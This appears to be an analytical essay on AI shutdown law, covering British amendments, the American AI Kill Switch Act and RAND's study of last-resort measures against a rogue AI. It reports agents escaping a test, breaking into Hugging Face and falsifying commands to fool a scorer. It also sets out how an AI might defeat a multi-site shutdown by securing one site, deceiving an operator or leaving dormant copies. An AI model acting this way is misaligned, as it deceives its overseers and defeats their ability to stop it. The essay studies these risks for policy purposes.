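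The attack itself would still not have justified an order, because it disrupted a company that hosts AI models and did not threaten lives or essential services on a large scale. If the same agents had got into a hospital network, ministers could have argued that the attack posed such a threat.

The new version also introduced a drafting error. Clement-Jones inserted a subsection on penalties, which moved the later subsections down by one, but the references to them stayed the same. The duty to tell an operator about its right to go to court therefore refers to the list of penalties instead of the enforcement powers. Parliament's lawyers could easily have corrected this, but if they hadn't, an operator challenging a shutdown would have noticed the error.

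### "Britain cannot simply turn AI off"

The British government rejected the idea on 11 September. In a statement quoted in LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack* (2026), a spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off", that blocking access to models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, and that companies were responsible for making their products safe. Officials said the government was considering more targeted measures against the most serious risks, but that any such measures would have to be proportionate.

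The first part of this answer is an objection to turning off AI in general, which neither Sobel nor Clement-Jones had proposed. Their clauses would have let a minister stop a particular system or building in an emergency. The second part of the answer is correct. If the agents attacking the electricity company were running in another country, British ministers could cut the company's connections to them but would need a foreign government or company to end the attack at its source.

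How much this limits a British switch depends on where the dangerous AI is running. Sobel noted that Greater London is Europe's largest data centre market, so a British order could reach many running copies of foreign models. But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own. Its ministers could close a data centre that runs models for customers, but they could seldom stop a company from training its next model. An American law could reach much more of that training, because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies.

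A power that works only against AI in British buildings could still be worth having if it costs little to keep ready. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a related objection, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology. A hospital that depends on an American model needs a way to carry on without it, whether a British minister stops the model or an American company withdraws it.

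British officials may also find it hard to judge whether a foreign model is dangerous. LBC cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had offered its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, only to vetted American organisations, leaving out Britain's AI testing institute. A minister might have to decide whether to shut down a system that no British official had tested.

TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues that a large organisation runs thousands of connected models and services, and that shutting them all down to stop one agent would do more damage than the agent. The executive would rather companies knew which credentials and network routes each agent can use, so that they could revoke one agent's access and leave everything else running.

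Companies should do that first, and the agents at Hugging Face are a good example of why. But it requires a complete and accurate list of what the company's agents can reach, and OpenAI took nine days to find one remaining version of its own model. A last-resort power is for cases where the precise methods have failed or nobody can carry them out in time.

### October: inspecting AI companies

The government proposed a different power in an amendment of 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment would help the government learn how security incidents involving AI happen and prevent repeats, and that more detailed regulations would follow after consultation with industry. According to Smith, who opposes the way ministers introduced it, the new clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world,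 test their systems, require them to carry out tests and impose sanctions on those that refuse.

Neither account mentions a power to order a shutdown. The government's clause deals mainly with detecting danger, while Sobel's and Clement-Jones's clauses cover the authority to order a shutdown and the means to carry it out. The two approaches would work well together, because inspectors could help a minister identify which system to stop, and the minister's power to order the shutdown would mean they didn't have to persuade the company.

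Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says that Lord Tarassenko also cited the July incident in support of three amendments to give Britain's AI Security Institute statutory powers. The same article reports 64 government amendments to the bill, including powers to force companies to submit technology contracts for security clearance.

Smith worries that more regulation will delay Britain's access to new models. She cites research that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the European Union, compared with the United States. Delays would matter for security, because defenders use the latest models to find weaknesses before attackers do. A shutdown order could also harm defenders. If the electricity company's defenders were using a model running in the building that the minister closed, they would lose it during the attack.

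Smith expected 26 October to be the only real opportunity for either House to examine the government's clause. By then the shutdown power had little chance of becoming law. Even if the Lords had voted for it against the government's wishes, the government's large majority in the Commons could have removed it. The TechRadar piece describes the proposal as "gone".

### The American bill and the incident that prompted it

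The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their AI systems. It would also let the government issue graduated orders, backed by penalties. Thresholds of $100 million and $500 million limit its reach. These are easy to check but only a rough guide to danger, because a small company can run a capable model that somebody else paid to develop.

Graduated orders improve on the British clauses, which mention only shutdown. They let a government restrict or suspend part of an AI's work when the evidence is too weak to justify stopping all of it. But officials may start with the mildest order because it is the easiest to defend. When Hugging Face closed one route at a time, the agents kept finding others. A series of mild orders could similarly give a persistent AI several days to adapt.

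The bill excludes both structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to outsiders. Either exclusion might have protected OpenAI's agents from an order in July, because ExploitGym is a structured test in the ordinary sense and OpenAI had not offered the research model to customers.

OpenAI might have lost that argument. A government lawyer could respond that the test ended when the agents left the test environment, because breaking into Hugging Face was not part of the test. That response might overcome the first exclusion, but it would not overcome the second, which depends on who can use the model rather than on what the model does.

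There are sensible reasons for both exclusions. Developers test models by trying to make them behave dangerously where they can do no harm. If every alarming result could lead to a government order, companies would have a reason to run fewer or easier tests. Excluding internal systems spares university groups and companies that experiment with models nobody else will use.

But developers have their most capable models internally before releasing them, and often test them without the safeguards that customers' versions have. A narrower exclusion would protect testing only until an agent reached the internet without permission or entered somebody else's computer, even if the developer had never released the model. Under that rule, the government could have ordered OpenAI's agents shut down in late May, when they first got onto the internet, assuming that OpenAI had told the government.

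The bill also has to become law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Otherwise it lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Damage or intent as the trigger

Sobel and Clement-Jones's condition depends on what has happened to a computer system and how much harm could follow, while some of the American bill's triggers depend on the AI itself, such as its goals or whether it is hiding something. The two kinds of trigger give different results in some simple cases.

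| Case | Compromise with catastrophic risk | Dangerous goals or concealment |
|---|---|---|
| Agents misread an instruction and black out a city | Met | Probably not met |
| Criminals use an AI to shut down hospitals | Met | Probably not met |
| Agents cheat in a test and falsify a few commands | Not met | Possibly met |
| An AI with a hidden goal recommends profitable factories | Not met | Met, but nobody could prove it |

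If nobody can reliably read an AI's goals, officials cannot reliably prove that a trigger based on goals has been met. A company with a lot of money at stake would demand that proof in court, and it could argue, often correctly, that the same behaviour has innocent explanations. The British condition avoids this problem because a blackout is just as dangerous when the AI that caused it was trying to be helpful.

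Concealment is easier to observe than goals, and some of the agents in July falsified commands. But they were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, which is a poor reason to shut down a company's models. An AI that concealed something more serious might also go undetected. Evidence of concealment would justify an inspection or a short pause, and graduated orders could allow either.

The weakness of the British condition is that a minister could act only after somebody's system had been compromised, even if an AI was known to be preparing an attack. People who want triggers based on goals are trying to make earlier action possible. Narayan's existing power already allows somewhat earlier action, and does so more simply, by covering the threat of a compromise.

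Neither kind of trigger helps with the factories in the last row, the case the shutdown test was meant for. The duties on equipment and exercises in Sobel's clause come closer, because they would apply before any emergency and would not require anyone to know the AI's goals. A law could go further and make a failed exercise a trigger. If an operator could not stop its own AI within a set time, the regulator could forbid the operator to expand until it could. Sobel's clause makes it an offence not to hold the exercises, but it specifies no consequence for failing one.

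### Doing only what the law requires

A legal duty can discourage companies from doing more than it requires. A company that has installed the required switch and held its yearly exercise could show both to its directors, its insurers and, after an accident, a court. If an engineer then asked for money to monitor the agents' reasoning, managers might reply that the company already complies with the law.

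Sobel's clause would have required working equipment and regular practice, which are harder to fake than a document, the only thing Montana's law requires. But staff who knew the date and script of every exercise could pass them all and still fail to act when an unclear alert arrived at night.

The objection is a stronger argument for designing the duty better than for having none. OpenAI had no such legal duty in June, and it left its monitoring software off for the tests that went wrong. A regulator could vary the exercises, hold some without warning and shorten the permitted time as equipment improved. It could also publish the results, so customers could compare companies that had all met the minimum. Companies would still tend to prepare for whatever the regulator measured, and a regulator with few AI experts might measure the wrong things for years.

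### Abuse by a government

A minister who can close a data centre because of a dangerous AI might also want to close one that hosts a newspaper or an opposition party's website. Governments have used such powers over networks. Ben Spencer, a Conservative, mentioned in the June debate that Iran had shut down its internet access.

The British clauses would have made this difficult but not impossible. The minister would have needed a real compromise that AI had caused or contributed to, and a likely catastrophe. But the definition of AI is so broad that it could include the software that recommends articles on a news site, and "contributed to" requires only a weak causal connection. The minister alone would have judged whether these conditions were met, possibly using secret intelligence. The enforcement powers had an even lower threshold, since officials could have used them when they believed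 that an offence "may be about to be committed".

Parliament would have heard the reasons within seven days, which is too late if the shutdown came in the last week of an election campaign. The court could have cancelled enforcement measures or ordered compensation, but also only after the shutdown. A better safeguard would be for the order to expire after, say, 48 hours unless a judge confirmed it. The minister could still act at once, but a government acting in bad faith would have to defend its evidence while the data centre was still closed.

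Sobel replied that somebody has to decide, and that an elected minister is more likely than a company to put the public first. He mentioned the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which already gives ministers wide emergency powers, so the new power is less of a departure than it sounds. But Parliament should probably first ask whether the existing powers are enough, because a bad government would inherit any new ones.

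### An attack through the switch

In the same debate, MPs warned that kill switches could be misused. Graeme Downie, a Labour MP, said that Chinese factories make more than 70% of the world's cellular modules, the small components that connect meters, vehicles and medical devices to the mobile network. He said a manufacturer under pressure from its government could disable large numbers of them with a software update. He cited John Deere, the American company that remotely locked stolen tractors after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Norwegian tests had found a similar ability in Chinese-designed buses, and Jim Allister, an MP from Northern Ireland, said London had ordered 500 Chinese buses.

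In Ukraine in 2015, hackers used the electricity companies' own controls to open most of the breakers and cut the power. A national switch for data centres would attract the same kind of attacker. Hackers who took it over could, within hours, cause the sort of disaster it was meant to prevent. An AI could also use it, perhaps to shut down the data centres that its opponents relied on.

How serious this is depends on whether the minister's channel operates the breakers directly. If it does, anyone who takes over the channel can turn off the buildings. Sobel's clause describes a safer channel, through which an operator receives an order and then carries it out. A hacker could send a false order through it but would still have to deceive the staff. They could guard against that by calling the ministry back on a separate line and requiring a second official to confirm the order. The breakers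 could then stay off the network altogether.

Information about the switches would also need protection. Sobel wanted ministers to publish a report every six months on what might cause an AI emergency. Narayan had opposed a different published review, on foreign ownership of essential services, because it would give "valuable insight for our adversaries". The reports could describe general dangers without explaining how each building shuts down, but inspectors and crews would still need those details, and somebody could steal them.

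Checking an order also takes time. A ten-minute delay for the call back and second confirmation would make little difference to most blackouts, but it could give an AI time to finish copying itself to another country. Staff could reduce that risk by cutting the building's outside connections as soon as an order arrived, then waiting for confirmation before cutting the power. A false order would then briefly interrupt customers' service, but the servers would keep running.

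## Stopping an AI everywhere at once: the RAND study

A shutdown order from a British minister, or from any other government, would apply only in that government's own country. If copies of a dangerous AI were running in a dozen countries, people would have to stop all of them, or enough that the rest could do little harm. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, examined what the United States could do about such an AI on its own. He told the reporter for Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) that people suggest "wild options" for these scenarios, and he wondered whether anyone could carry them out. He studied three and concluded that none is likely to be reliable.

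### What the study assumed

In the study, Vermeer asks why an emergency plan should include one extreme measure and not another. In the scenario, an AI outside human control has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens imminent catastrophe for humanity and the American government. The AI is built into important systems and can keep running without human maintenance. By that point it would no longer need people, so their only leverage would be their ability to damage it.

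Vermeer's study is about what people could still try if the ordinary ways of shutting down an AI had failed. He considered only measures that could reach the whole world and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. This excluded cutting power to particular data centres, splitting up networks, and trying to deter or persuade the AI. He thinks these excluded measures are probably a critical part of any overall strategy, so his pessimism about the three he studied is little evidence against them.

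### Three last resorts

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, where each explosion produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics and power grids below. Vermeer thinks this would be worth doing only if four things were true:

- The pulse does enough damage to the equipment the AI needs.
- The United States has enough suitable weapons and can deliver them.
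- The attack harms the AI's plans more than it harms people's efforts to survive.
- Other nuclear powers do not retaliate.

Nobody can test the first assumption without setting off a pulse, and the walls of a large data centre might protect the computers inside. The fourth is also doubtful, because other governments would see what looked exactly like a nuclear first strike. Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four would hold, especially for a worldwide attack. If people knew which sites to hit, he would expect less drastic measures to be better, such as cutting the power to a group of data centres or a region.

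A second option is to shut down the internet so that the AI could not make more copies of itself or coordinate existing ones. The United States could try to disrupt the systems that direct internet traffic and look up addresses, or physically disconnect the main junctions. Vermeer thinks disrupting those systems might work for a time. But the government would need control of many organisations at once, some abroad, and a capable AI might find its own routes. He considers physical disconnection infeasible unless somebody first rebuilds the internet to allow it. Hospitals, banks and emergency services would lose connections they depend on. Even a successful shutdown would leave every existing copy running, and people would have to organise to remove the copies without the internet.

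The third option is to fight the AI with other AI. Vermeer describes two kinds of tool, neither of which exists. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue AI needed. A "hunter/killer" would find copies of the rogue AI and delete them. He thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other two options and would do less damage to what people depend on, but he calls them highly speculative. A hunter under tight human control might be too restricted to beat an unrestricted opponent, though it could run on whole data centres while the rogue AI scavenged for computing power. The vermin should ideally have an off switch, but Vermeer treats it as optional, partly because the rogue AI might find and use it. Without the switch, people could defeat the rogue AI but be left with vermin that they cannot stop.

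Vermeer suggests combining the options, starting with AI tools, then restricting the internet, and using the nuclear pulse only if everything else has failed. He doubts that even this would be enough and concludes that preventing such a crisis matters most.

Vermeer doesn't estimate how long any of the options would take to prepare, but he says planning has to happen before a crisis because governments that start negotiating during one will be too late. Much of his pessimism comes from the study's assumption that one country acts alone without preparation. Governments that had agreed on a plan beforehand could combine local, regional and national shutdowns, which he thinks would do less damage and have a better chance of working.

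Participants in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, a series of role-playing exercises on advanced AI, reached a similar view. They played an American president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They wanted to have the necessary capabilities and a detailed plan before such a crisis, though an exercise cannot show that a plan would work. They also saw working out who was behind the attack as a central problem, and the attack on Hugging Face later raised the same problem.

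### Why a switch in every building may not be enough

Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. If each site has a complete copy of the model, closing one site slows the service but does not end it.

Take an invented case in which a dangerous AI has complete copies of itself at 20 sites. Each site has a good off switch and a trained crew, who have a 95% chance of stopping it in time. If the outcomes are independent, so that success at one site says nothing about success at another, the chance of stopping all 20 is

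0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

At least one copy would therefore survive about 64% of the time, although an inspector visiting any one building would probably be satisfied with it. To have a 95% chance of stopping all 20, the crews would need a 99.7% chance at each site, which means failing about once in 390 attempts instead of once in 20.

Real outcomes are seldom independent. One company may own all the sites and run them from the same control room. Sites with different owners may use the same control software or rely on the same telephone network to receive the order. The AI may also be working against the crews. The table shows how much this matters, even though each site still has a 95% chance of being stopped in every row.

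| What links the 20 sites | Chance of stopping all of them | What survives otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36% | Usually one or two sites |
| One control room stops either every site or none | 95% | All 20 sites |
| The AI has secretly secured one site, which could be any of them | 0% | One site |

A complete stop is much more likely when all 20 sites have the same owner, but they all keep running if that owner refuses to act or somebody has tampered with the control room. Separate owners make that failure less likely, though they also make it more likely that one site gets missed.

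The last row is the most worrying. An AI trying to avoid shutdown needs to defeat only one of the 20 crews, so it can put all its effort into one building, perhaps by deceiving the operator there. Inspectors who tested a site at random would find a working switch 19 times out of 20, even though the whole system could not be stopped. Colgan and colleagues make the related point that when several safeguards fail together, it may not be by chance, because a hostile AI would try to cause this.

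How much one surviving site matters depends on how fast the AI can spread again. If it can move to new computers before people can detect it and issue another order, stopping the other 19 sites achieves little, and Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work in that case. If it can't, and the sites are the same size, the AI has lost 95% of its computing power. In Mohseni's bargaining model, a credible threat to cut that much would give people a great deal of leverage, even though carrying it out would not get rid of the AI.

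### A few large sites or many small ones?

There may be fewer than twenty sites, or they may at least be easy to find. The most capable models need enormous numbers of chips, and someone has to supply the electricity to run them. An April 2026 article from *The Atlantic*, copied in the AI Incident Database, reports that OpenAI has announced plans for facilities needing more than 30 gigawatts, which exceeds New England's highest recorded demand. It also reports that Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google have made more than $600 billion in capital investments since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, much of it in data centres. Jesse Jenkins, a climate modeller at Princeton, told the magazine that these facilities are the "largest single points of consumption of electricity in history".

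Large data centre campuses would be hard to hide. Crusoe's two data centres at the Goodnight wind farm in Texas would together use 525.5 megawatts. If OpenAI built its 30 gigawatts in campuses of that size, it would need about 57 of them. A government could keep a list of them all, with a contact for each.

If each of the 57 switches had an independent 95% chance of working, all of them would work only about 5% of the time. But OpenAI would be using all the buildings, whoever owned them, so one instruction to OpenAI might stop its models everywhere. That makes the example with one control room a better guide here than the one with independent sites.

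These figures describe plans and spending, not how many buildings run any particular model. They are also a better guide to where a company could train its next model than to where a finished model could run. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run a dangerous AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. In Karnofsky's illustration, if a group of computers needed a year to train a human-level AI, a thousandth of those computers could then run about 300,000 copies of it.

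Concentration therefore helps most before a dangerous model exists, when a government that controls a few dozen sites could stop companies from training it. After an escape, concentration would do little to help find the last copy, but it would still limit the AI's growth somewhat, because an AI hiding on small sites would need large sites or a great many small ones to get back to full strength.

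### Which unit has to be stoppable?

Anyone who applies the shutdown test has to decide what people must be able to stop. The scope can range from one agent to the whole world.

| Unit | What a working stop would end | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent or customer account | One task, or all of one customer's agents | The same model working for somebody else |
| Chip | Computing on any chip that needs permission to run | Chips without the mechanism |
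| Building | Everything running at one site | Copies elsewhere |
| Company | Every copy the company runs | Copies that customers or thieves run |
| Country | Every site the government can reach | Copies abroad |
| World | Every copy | Nothing, but nobody has this power |

The building is a sensible choice for a robot factory or a water plant, because the machines that could do harm are there, but not for the AI that directs them, which may run in another state and manage forty other factories.

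For an AI model, the company is a better place to start. OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026 without visiting any buildings, although it overlooked one version at first. But a company can't stop systems that only its customers control. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical firm that licenses a leading model, adapts it for hacking and runs it on rented computers. The licence restricts what the firm may build but gives the developer no way to stop the adapted agent. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, while showing the firm false logs. The danger is modest, far short of Vermeer's catastrophe, and the hardware can be identified. Even so, Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut the power quickly.

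Axios reports that MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, sells a small-scale shutdown tool that can halt one request, one agent or a whole company account by blocking the credentials the agents need. Using such a switch interrupts little, but it would not stop an agent that had obtained credentials nobody knew about.

Chips would be the most useful unit if anyone could make the idea work. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that run only with valid authorisation. A government could then stop an AI without finding it, by refusing to renew the chips' authorisation. Versions of the technology exist, but Axios reports that engineers would have to make them much harder to defeat, and that the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require them. Chips already in use without the mechanism would keep working for years. Anyone who learned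 to forge the authorisation could also keep every chip running.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) discusses emergency stops at the level of the facility, the country and the world. (Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so their opinions are not entirely independent.) He thinks people are unlikely ever to need to close just two or three data centres. An AI that one building cannot contain has probably already spread widely, so the response would have to go straight from one site to large parts of the network. If so, a country that has practised closing only single buildings has not practised most of what it would need to do. The July incident is a partial exception, because the agents used computers at several companies but OpenAI could still stop them from its own computers.

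The test would be better if it covered each AI system everywhere it runs. An inspector would ask where copies are running, how many separate companies and governments would have to agree to stop them, and whether they have ever done so together. A company could rehearse its own part by withdrawing one model from every site for an hour while customers used an older one. This would expose forgotten copies and sites that are slow to withdraw the model, which an inspector visiting one building would miss. It would not reveal stolen copies, because they would not be on the company's list.

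### A stop that people can survive

People could shut down the whole world's AI by destroying the power grids, but the harm would be too great for this to guarantee them shutdown authority. Gruetzemacher puts widespread emergency shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure in his most severe class of response. He expects them to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water, and would use them only if humanity was about to lose control of its own future. The Daejeon outage showed how hard it is to do without a few hundred government services for some weeks, even with the rest of the country working normally.

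Vermeer's third condition for the nuclear pulse was that it must hurt the AI more than it hurts people, and this condition might well not be met. An AI with shielded robots or stored backups could recover while people still lacked the electricity, computers and communications they needed to fight it. The pulse could then help the AI win, so being able to destroy infrastructure that both sides depend on does not mean that people can stop the AI.

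The damage might also have to continue because, as Gruetzemacher points out, containing an AI is different from eliminating it. He warns that a hostile AI could leave dormant copies on ordinary people's devices, ready to restart when life returned to normal. If people restored the networks too early, they would face the same threat again. His surest remedy is to leave some of the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the equipment, which he thinks people are unlikely to accept.

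Threatening a ruinous shutdown might still deter an AI that believed the threat, much as nuclear weapons can deter an attack even if nobody would survive the retaliation. But an AI that understood people would know that a government hesitates to starve its own citizens, and might reasonably bet that it would never order the shutdown.

Governments could make the threat of a large shutdown more believable by reducing the harm it would do. Gruetzemacher recommends strengthening food supplies, medicine production and backup power, so that officials would be more willing to order a shutdown and an AI would be less sure of getting away with a takeover. He thinks this is politically easier than slowing AI development, and much of it would also help in a war or a solar storm. Whether a national power cut counts as shutdown authority could therefore depend on food stocks and on whether people can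 still run water pumps by hand.
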